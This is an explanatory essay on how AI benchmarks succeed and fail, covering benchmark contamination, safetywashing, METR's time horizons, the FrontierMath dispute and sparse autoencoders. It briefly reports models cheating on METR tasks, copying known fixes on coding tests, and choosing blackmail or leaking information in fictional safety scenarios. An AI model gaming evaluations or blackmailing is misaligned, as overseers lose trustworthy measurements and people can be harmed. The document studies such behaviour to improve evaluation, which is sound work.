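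Hardt concludes that model rankings on a benchmark reliably carry over to new tests, but accuracies do not. If harder images lower every model's score by 12 points, one that scored 76 falls to 64 and one that scored 70 falls to 58, but the first is still better. In 2015, Hardt and Avrim Blum showed that a ranking holds up much better under repeated use if it reports a new score only when that score clearly beats the record. Researchers who mostly care about the record behave a little as if they followed this rule. Still, neither point guarantees that rankings will hold, and Hardt attributes much of the success to luck.

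Hardt thinks common tests may be becoming less reliable for comparing models. ImageNet's competitors trained on the same images, whereas today's language models train on huge amounts of internet text, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more text like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, to even out their preparation.

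Language models also do many tasks, so benchmarks often combine many scores into one ranking. Suppose a benchmark orders models by the sum of their ranks on each task, and model A beats model B at coding and mathematics but loses at translation. A's ranks add up to 4 and B's to 5, so A comes first. Now suppose two more models join that are worse than both at coding and mathematics but rank between B and A at translation. A falls to fourth place in translation and its total rises to 6, while B's stays at 5. B now comes first, although neither A nor B has changed. Social choice theorists have long known of this problem in elections, and no method of combining rankings avoids every such fault.

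Testing becomes harder when models become as good as the people who mark them. Developers can use one model to judge another, but such judges favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with a small number of human marks. Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

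### How two coding tests failed

SWE-bench Verified is a coding test whose answers are already public. The original SWE-bench took real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. A program then runs two sets of tests, one to check the repair and one to check that everything else still works. Because many of the original problems were unfair, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and in 2024 published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers across the industry adopted it, and OpenAI also used such results to track dangerous capabilities.

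By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated the slowdown by reviewing 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In one, the hidden tests call a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

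That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. A perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models were already close to the ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID.

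These faults affect a ranking differently. An unfair test lowers the scores of all models that haven't memorised the answers, much as harder images did. Memorisation helps whichever model had more of the answers in its training data, so it can put the wrong model first.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. CAIS, a safety organisation, also adopted the test, partly to inform discussions of AI safety, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while five engineers per task, working in parallel, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

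Some of these faults make the test too easy, because an incomplete repair can pass when the tests check too little of the requested feature. OpenAI's first audit would have tended to miss such cases, because it covered only problems that a model had often failed. A score of 80.3 per cent means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound even on the lower count of broken tasks, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks, whether through lucky guesses, lax tests or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

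The auditors disagree about how many of the test's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports a separate check of the whole set that judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The test's maintainers did not reply when told. The estimates differ partly because each audit counted different things as broken, and engineers can reasonably disagree about how much a programmer should infer from a vague request.

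To find these faults, auditors had to understand software tests and look for signs of memorisation, but they did not need a theory of deep learning. CAIS and the developers had relied on the same test for different purposes, so its faults affected both.

### What a single score leaves out

Even a sound test can narrow the range of methods a field studies. Koch and Peterson attribute AI's most dramatic progress largely to researchers letting outsiders set the goals. But in about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018, they found that work on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013 while work on other methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing quickly, the other methods' share of it shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture".

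They blame it partly on careers, because a researcher who needs a record score to publish takes the least risk by adjusting the current best system. Accuracy also displaced other aims. Early papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which encouraged people to build systems that learned from little data. Later papers mostly had a table of accuracies instead. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, adds that deep learning and benchmarking reinforced each other. Large networks got the best scores, and reviewers had little else to judge them by because they could not follow what went on inside the networks.

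Benchmarking alone cannot explain why the field narrowed to neural networks, because researchers had used benchmarks for 25 years before 2012 and their methods stayed varied. Koch and Peterson credit that variety to peer review, rival theories and a shortage of data and computing power, which kept the methods close in performance. Graphics chips and huge data sets then gave neural networks a large lead, and the technology companies that owned most of the chips and data had little reason to pursue other methods. Shared benchmarks probably sped up the move to neural networks, but it is hard to tell from publication counts by how much.

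Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about ideas that look weak at first. They argue that researchers turned away from neural networks in the late 1990s because support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, though neural networks later overtook them. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes, claimed no advantage over existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they also want long-term funding and places to publish work that can't yet compete on a score.

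### Alchemy or engineering

In a dispute with Ali Rahimi in December 2017, LeCun gave a different explanation for why researchers abandoned neural networks. Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award for an older paper at NIPS, the field's main conference, and Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in the acceptance talk. LeCun replied the next day (Synced, 2017).

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun says that researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked well in practice, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed and researchers preferred methods they could analyse. LeCun therefore blames too much respect for theory, whereas Lotfi and colleagues blame the benchmarks. The 1999 MNIST ranking supports LeCun's explanation, since his networks were level with support vector machines or slightly ahead.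 Support vector machines briefly took the lead a few years later, which fits the benchmark explanation better. Neural networks were also slow and awkward to train, so researchers had a practical reason to avoid them regardless of theory.

LeCun argued more broadly that engineering has nearly always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that theorists rarely take on a complicated subject until it has practical importance. The thermometer fits his pattern fairly well, but his examples show only that people can build useful things without a theory, which Rahimi and Recht had not denied.

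*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) regretted that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". Engineers adjust a network's design until the usual training procedure works on it. A new procedure that fits the training data faster may then do worse on the test data, because the design was adjusted to suit the usual one. A high score shows that the design and procedure work together, but not which part is responsible. The paper called for controlled experiments to separate their effects.

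Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind made a similar complaint in a *Science* report quoted by MindBlog (2018). He said that a paper was more likely to be published if it beat a benchmark than if it explained how the software worked. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," LeCun said, adding that engineering is messy. He feared that shifting effort towards understanding would slow innovation.

The reader's complaint is fair where failure is dangerous, but LeCun was right that researchers could make progress before they understood their methods. Recht's later work on ImageNet was the kind of experiment he and Rahimi had asked for. It required no theory of deep learning, and researchers could use it, unlike a record score, to tell which part of their results to trust.

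Lotfi and colleagues doubt that the success of benchmarks will carry over to safety. People have to work out together what counts as safe, whereas whether a system has transcribed a word correctly doesn't depend on who judges it. Higher scores meant real progress in speech and images, but nobody has yet established that they would in safety.

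## Benchmarks used for both safety and capabilities

A rising safety score may show only that models are getting better at everything. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how often this happens. The models it tested are now long out of date, so its figures are only of historical interest, but anyone can apply its method to newer models.

### A score for general ability

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models, the smallest with half a billion adjustable weights and the largest with 180 billion. They collected each model's results on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled them so that every test had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If B(i, j) is the rescaled result of model i on test j, the model's capabilities score is

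C(i) = Σ w(j) · B(i, j).

Ren and colleagues chose the weights w by principal component analysis, which spreads the models' scores out as far as possible, instead of using equal weights to take an average. The resulting score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation across all twelve tests and ranged from −7.56 for the weakest model to 4.85 for the strongest.

They then took the same models' results on safety benchmarks, reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Two of the ordinary capabilities tests had a correlation of 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from another capabilities test. Ren and colleagues called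 anything below 0.4 low. These are some of their results:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people of different ages, genders and races alike | 0.33 |
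| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventures | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. The table includes QuALITY because safety researchers had used it in experiments on how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, served the same purpose and had a correlation of 0.78.

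Ren and colleagues also estimated how much computation went into training 21 of the models. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with these estimates, so a developer could expect a model to score as more truthful simply from a bigger training run.

It was hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with general capability. More capable models were usually better at recognising moral norms, but they were also more sycophantic. Scores on older adversarial tests, which use deliberately confusing sentences, mostly rose with general capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not, although researchers had made much the same arguments for both kinds of test. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should measure these correlations instead of choosing problems by abstract argument. Measuring them requires no theory of deep learning, but without a theory nobody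 can say whether the same correlations will hold for the next generation of models.

### How a score can rise without any safety work

Calibration shows most clearly what a high correlation can hide. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure, which helps users decide when to trust it. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right with frequency p, then

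Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures calibration. The second depends only on how often the model is right. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Accuracy term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| New | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| New but overconfident | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

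The old model was already perfectly calibrated, so the new model's much better Brier score cannot come from better calibration. Even the overconfident model has a better Brier score than the old one, despite its worse calibration. Among real chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy, but a correlation of 0.20 between the calibration term alone and accuracy.

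The Brier score is still reasonable for comparing two methods of calibrating one model, because the model's accuracy hardly changes. It misleads when used to compare different models. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's notation, both comparisons use the same measurement M, but only the first can rely on the assumption A that accuracy stays fixed.

The bias benchmark BBQ has two sets of questions. The first gives too little information to answer, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The second supplies the missing information and mainly tests reading comprehension, and scores on it have a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities. BBQ's designers presented the second set only as a comparison for the first, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers reported results on it as evidence of safety.

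### Objections and later tests

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post in which Ren and colleagues summarised their advice, urges safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. A commenter objected that the correlations between safety and capabilities scores depend on which models are in the sample. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two scores may rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capabilities could also add a few heavily safety-trained models to the sample.

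A co-author of the paper largely agreed, replying that the correlations do not establish a cause and may not hold for later models, but are a practical starting point for deciding which problems will last. The sample was also less varied than it sounds, since eight of the 26 models were different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, shows how much the sample of models can affect a correlation between benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. Results from seven models suggested a trade-off in which models that refused harmful tasks more often were worse at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of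 the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes repeating a result from reaching the same conclusion with a different set-up. The figure of −0.64 might have been repeatable, but a different set-up did not lead to the same conclusion.

Another objection is that general ability may be part of safety. A medical chatbot that knows more about drug interactions will give less dangerous advice. *Safetywashing* grants that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but would leave such improvements to capabilities researchers, who will make them anyway. That is sensible advice for someone deciding which research to fund, but a hospital choosing a chatbot has no reason to care whether the number of dangerous mistakes fell because of safety research or a larger training run.

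Ability can also make a system more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. WMDP measures that kind of knowledge, and its correlation of −0.88 with capabilities means that it is close to a capabilities test with the scoring reversed. Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing because a developer cannot improve the score by making a model more capable. However, an assessor could learn most of the same information by giving the model an ordinary science exam.

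A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. In AgentHarm, one of the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, a model that attempts a harmful task and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour, with only 4 per cent of those cases right.

It is still unclear whether more capable agents behave worse. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. Among Wang and colleagues' first 21 models, the more capable ones more often chose blackmail or leaked information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding such behaviour.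 The correlation shrank to −0.16 in a sample of 40, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the relationship had changed. Wang and colleagues measured capability partly with GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark two years earlier.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to a review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR first paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. It took the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task, and then gave the same tasks to the models. If p is a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, METR's method amounts to fitting the curve

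ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t),

where β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the model succeeds half the time, so h is called its 50 per cent time horizon. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.6. The model then completes about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks, and it reaches 80 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Nobody would hire a person with that record to do an hour's work unsupervised.

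METR's first analysis found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. Many people who worry about AI risk read this as a warning. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* took the recent pace as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away. Developers use similar measures to track their own progress. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what models can do in practice. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI, and reports that the length of real tasks that models completed inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

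Part of the dispute concerns the use of human working time as a scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that exams and personality tests calibrated on people may measure something different in a language model. Human working time is a convenient unit, but researchers have to check that it also orders tasks by difficulty for models.

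Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. Over two years, the horizon would become about 21 times longer at the old rate and about 48 times longer at the new one.

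ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the times humans took to complete the tasks. METR had treated these times as exact, even though some were based on only a few successful attempts and others were estimates because there were no successful attempts. Accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

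An error of a factor of 2.3 in a model's measured time horizon is far more serious for an assessor than for a forecaster. With a doubling time of 131 days, it moves the predicted date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months. But if an assessor had to decide whether a model with a measured horizon of 20 hours had passed a danger threshold of 40 hours, they couldn't tell from the measurement, because the true horizon could be anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours.

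Time-horizon estimates become much more uncertain when models cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026 METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. An engineer would probably count a cheated task as a failure because the work is not done, while a safety assessor may learn more from the cheating than from any of the figures.

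In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. This supports Naam's complaint that most benchmarks favour work a computer can mark, though it does not show how long the weakness will last.

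### FrontierMath and who sees the answers

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The best models solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent, and Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

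In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's special access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part had they known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that a contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

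Even a developer that keeps such a promise could use the problems to choose among its own models. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 20 per cent of such problems in the long run. On a set of 300 problems, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would score around 24 per cent. Choosing that version could raise the reported result by a few points, but this kind of selection could not explain a rise from 2 per cent to 25 per cent.

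Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's result but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10 per cent. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different amounts of computing power and different selections of problems, so the score does not show that OpenAI had misused its access.

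This dispute was about money, secrecy and access, so a theory of deep learning would not have resolved it. The mathematicians were in a worse position than Grinnell's amateur collectors, who did not have to accept his theory of evolution but did know which museum would get their specimens. A contributor may write hard problems to warn the public how quickly AI is improving, but if one developer can see the answers, the problems may also help it improve its models.

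### Guiding research and certifying a system

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo thinks that people who defend benchmarks and people who attack them often have different uses in mind. A researcher uses a score as a compass, to find out whether a change has improved a model. This requires models to be ranked correctly, but their exact scores matter little. The ranking largely held on Recht's new ImageNet images. A regulator who uses a score as a certificate needs the score itself to be meaningful, to decide whether a system is good enough to allow.

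Apart from the unequal training that Hardt worries about, a badly chosen score can also mislead a field by ranking the wrong model first. R-Judge, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to label records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 and outrank five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A developer who followed that ranking could choose a model that labels everything unsafe.

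Safety and capabilities researchers could in principle use all three kinds of benchmark to guide their work, but their disagreements began at different levels of coordination.

| Benchmark | Same procedure | Results accepted | Same conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks such as TruthfulQA | Yes | Largely | No. Some developers report safer models where Ren and colleagues see more capable ones |
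| METR's time horizon | Rarely, since most people rely on METR to run it | The trend more than the levels | No. Forecasters and critics differ about what it implies for real work |
| FrontierMath in January 2025 | Not yet, since only OpenAI had tested o3 | Not by everyone | No. People disagreed about how much o3's score showed |

Safety and capabilities researchers both accept results from TruthfulQA. They also accept the trend in METR's time horizon measurements, although most of the people who argue about it have never run the tasks. Both groups could have shared FrontierMath's procedure, but in the dispute over o3's score, outsiders had to take the result on trust, and some did not.

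Nobody reached the third grade, but that does little harm when a score is used only to guide research. Koyejo notes that a developer who misreads a benchmark during research mostly wastes its own time and money. If a regulator misreads one and approves a dangerous system, other people suffer the consequences. A company can also try a product on a small scale before committing to it, but a regulator often needs evidence in advance, from developers who have a strong incentive to train their models for whatever test the rules name.

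Certificates exist for aircraft and medical devices. Koyejo thinks a comparable certificate for a general AI system would have to predict how the system behaves where people use it, and that in most cases nobody yet knows how to build one. Evaluators could begin by checking whether models with better safety scores cause fewer incidents after release. They would need developers to share incident records, and the check would work only for failures that are common enough to count and mild enough that releasing the model is an acceptable risk.

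## Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool with disputed assumptions

Benchmarks record only a model's answers, so some researchers look inside the network for further evidence of how it will behave. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for "features", properties of the input that a network usually represents across many neurons.

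A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for features automatically. It rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the most ambitious hope for the tool, which is that researchers could list every feature in a model and might then be able to check that the model will never lie. That would require a complete and correct dictionary, but a much worse one can still give an engineer a clue to why a model gives odd answers.

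### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads, it turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, which every layer then adds to. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, the list has 768 numbers. A researcher chooses one layer, runs a large amount of text through the model and records the list, x, at every word. The autoencoder encodes x as a much longer list f, most of it zeros, and then rebuilds x from f:

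f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts. Each column of W₂ is one dictionary entry, a direction of length 1 in the space of possible x's. The number f(i) says how much of entry i to use. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f(i)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list, and the second is a penalty for using the dictionary. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a less accurate copy. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries, with k often between 32 and 150.

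A toy version of TopK takes a list of two numbers, x, and has three dictionary entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each entry by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers in x and adding the products. With k = 1, it keeps only the highest score.

| x | Scores | f | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2, 1.6 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
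| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 3, 2, 3.4 | (0, 0, 3.4) | (2.04, 2.72) | 1.44 |

The autoencoder handles the first three rows perfectly, although its dictionary has more entries than x has numbers. If the first two features are both present in the last row, one at strength 3 and the other at strength 2, the autoencoder reports the third feature, which is absent, because it can use only one entry.

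The third row is ambiguous in a different way. The list (3, 4) is five units of the third entry, but it is also three units of the first plus four of the second, and neither version has any error. Under the original penalty, the single entry has a loss of 5λ and the pair has a loss of 7λ, but the lower loss doesn't show that the network itself uses the single entry. The penalty also makes the reading too small. If λ is 1, the loss is smallest when the third entry has a value of 4.5 instead of 5. This shrinkage is one reason researchers developed other designs.

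Training does not label the autoencoder's entries. To label one, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active, or have another language model summarise what those texts have in common.

### What the tool assumes

The autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up fixed directions, so it is a natural tool for people who think that features are directions, each present to a greater or lesser degree. The penalty suits a network in which few features are active at once. A third idea, superposition, explains why the dictionary should be so large. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, though with some interference between them.

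*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of the field, treats all of these assumptions as unproven. Researchers have often changed a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activity, which supports the idea that features are directions. But they have also found features that no single direction describes well, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Other researchers suspect that features do not exist as separate objects and only seem to because of how the network's parts interact. The evidence for superposition is also indirect. Superposition predicts neurons that respond to unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

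Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature that would settle these disputes. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activity that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A direction fits this definition, and so does a circle. They add that a model may represent one concept, such as refusing a request, in several places, so finding one direction that controls refusals does not show that it is the only one.

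Someone can use a sparse autoencoder without believing any of the three ideas. A user only has to read enough examples to accept that an entry is active mainly on legal citations. A claim that the entry causes a behaviour needs an experiment. Barez and colleagues suggest switching the entry off to see whether the behaviour disappears, switching it on alone to see whether the behaviour appears, and checking that nothing else changes. The biologists Hacking described came to trust their microscopes in much the same way, by prodding what they saw.

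Users cannot avoid these assumptions when they draw a conclusion from an entry being inactive. For example, an assessor might argue that a model was not deceiving anyone because no entry for deception was active. This argument works only if the model represents deception in a form the dictionary can capture, the dictionary contains it, and the entry is active every time the model deceives. The claim that instruments carry theoretical assumptions is therefore right about this use of the tool, but much less so about its other uses.

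### Who uses it

Training a full set of dictionaries takes a lot of computing power, so people often download an existing set. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope for its open Gemma 2 models and later a second set for Gemma 3, and another group published Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Visitors to the website Neuronpedia can type a sentence and see which dictionary entries activate. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes software for training new autoencoders.

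*Open Problems* shows how widely researchers share these methods. Its contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organisation Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, as well as academics at Harvard and MIT. The goals it sets out include monitoring models for signs of danger, making models train and run better, and learning about protein folding from networks that predict it. Biologists have trained sparse autoencoders on protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text. They have an advantage over someone looking for deception because they can compare an autoencoder's entry with a catalogue of known binding sites.

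When researchers download the same autoencoders, their results are easy to compare, but a finding can look better confirmed than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting values for training. Another team had matched entries between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the common seed. Similarly, two laboratories that download the same dictionary will agree about what is in it, but their agreement is not independent confirmation.

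### Do two training runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They trained both on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same eight billion word fragments in the same order. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 32,768 entries. Because the order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair the entries one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

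By that standard, the two runs shared 42 per cent of their entries. Even with nine runs, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical run appeared in no other. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared only 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 entries.

The 0.7 threshold seems fair. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows partners to differ considerably. At least some of the unmatched entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description could be used to pick out the right texts with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other run responded to letters inside longer words.

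Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose note that such studies used smaller dictionaries and the original penalty, and they also found that design more stable than TopK. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Researchers who moved to larger TopK dictionaries were therefore making their entries less repeatable, and they could not have detected this from a reconstruction score.

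In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unstable entries are. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each entry from one run reappeared in the other 95. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most entries reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. This does not show that the tool had improved since 2025, because the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and only the decoder directions had to match.

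The unstable entries mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing some stable entries with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable entries are active less often. Removing the stable ones damaged the rebuilt activity and the model's prediction of the next word far more. Unstable entries also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries.

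Taken together, the unstable entries from one run covered much the same region of the network's activity as those from another, so they were not simply noise. Suppose a network represents something as a position in a flat plane, as with the circle of weekdays. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough to rebuild any point in the plane, and so are three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, which is a similarity of 0.5. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches between the two runs, although both had captured the whole plane. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual features.

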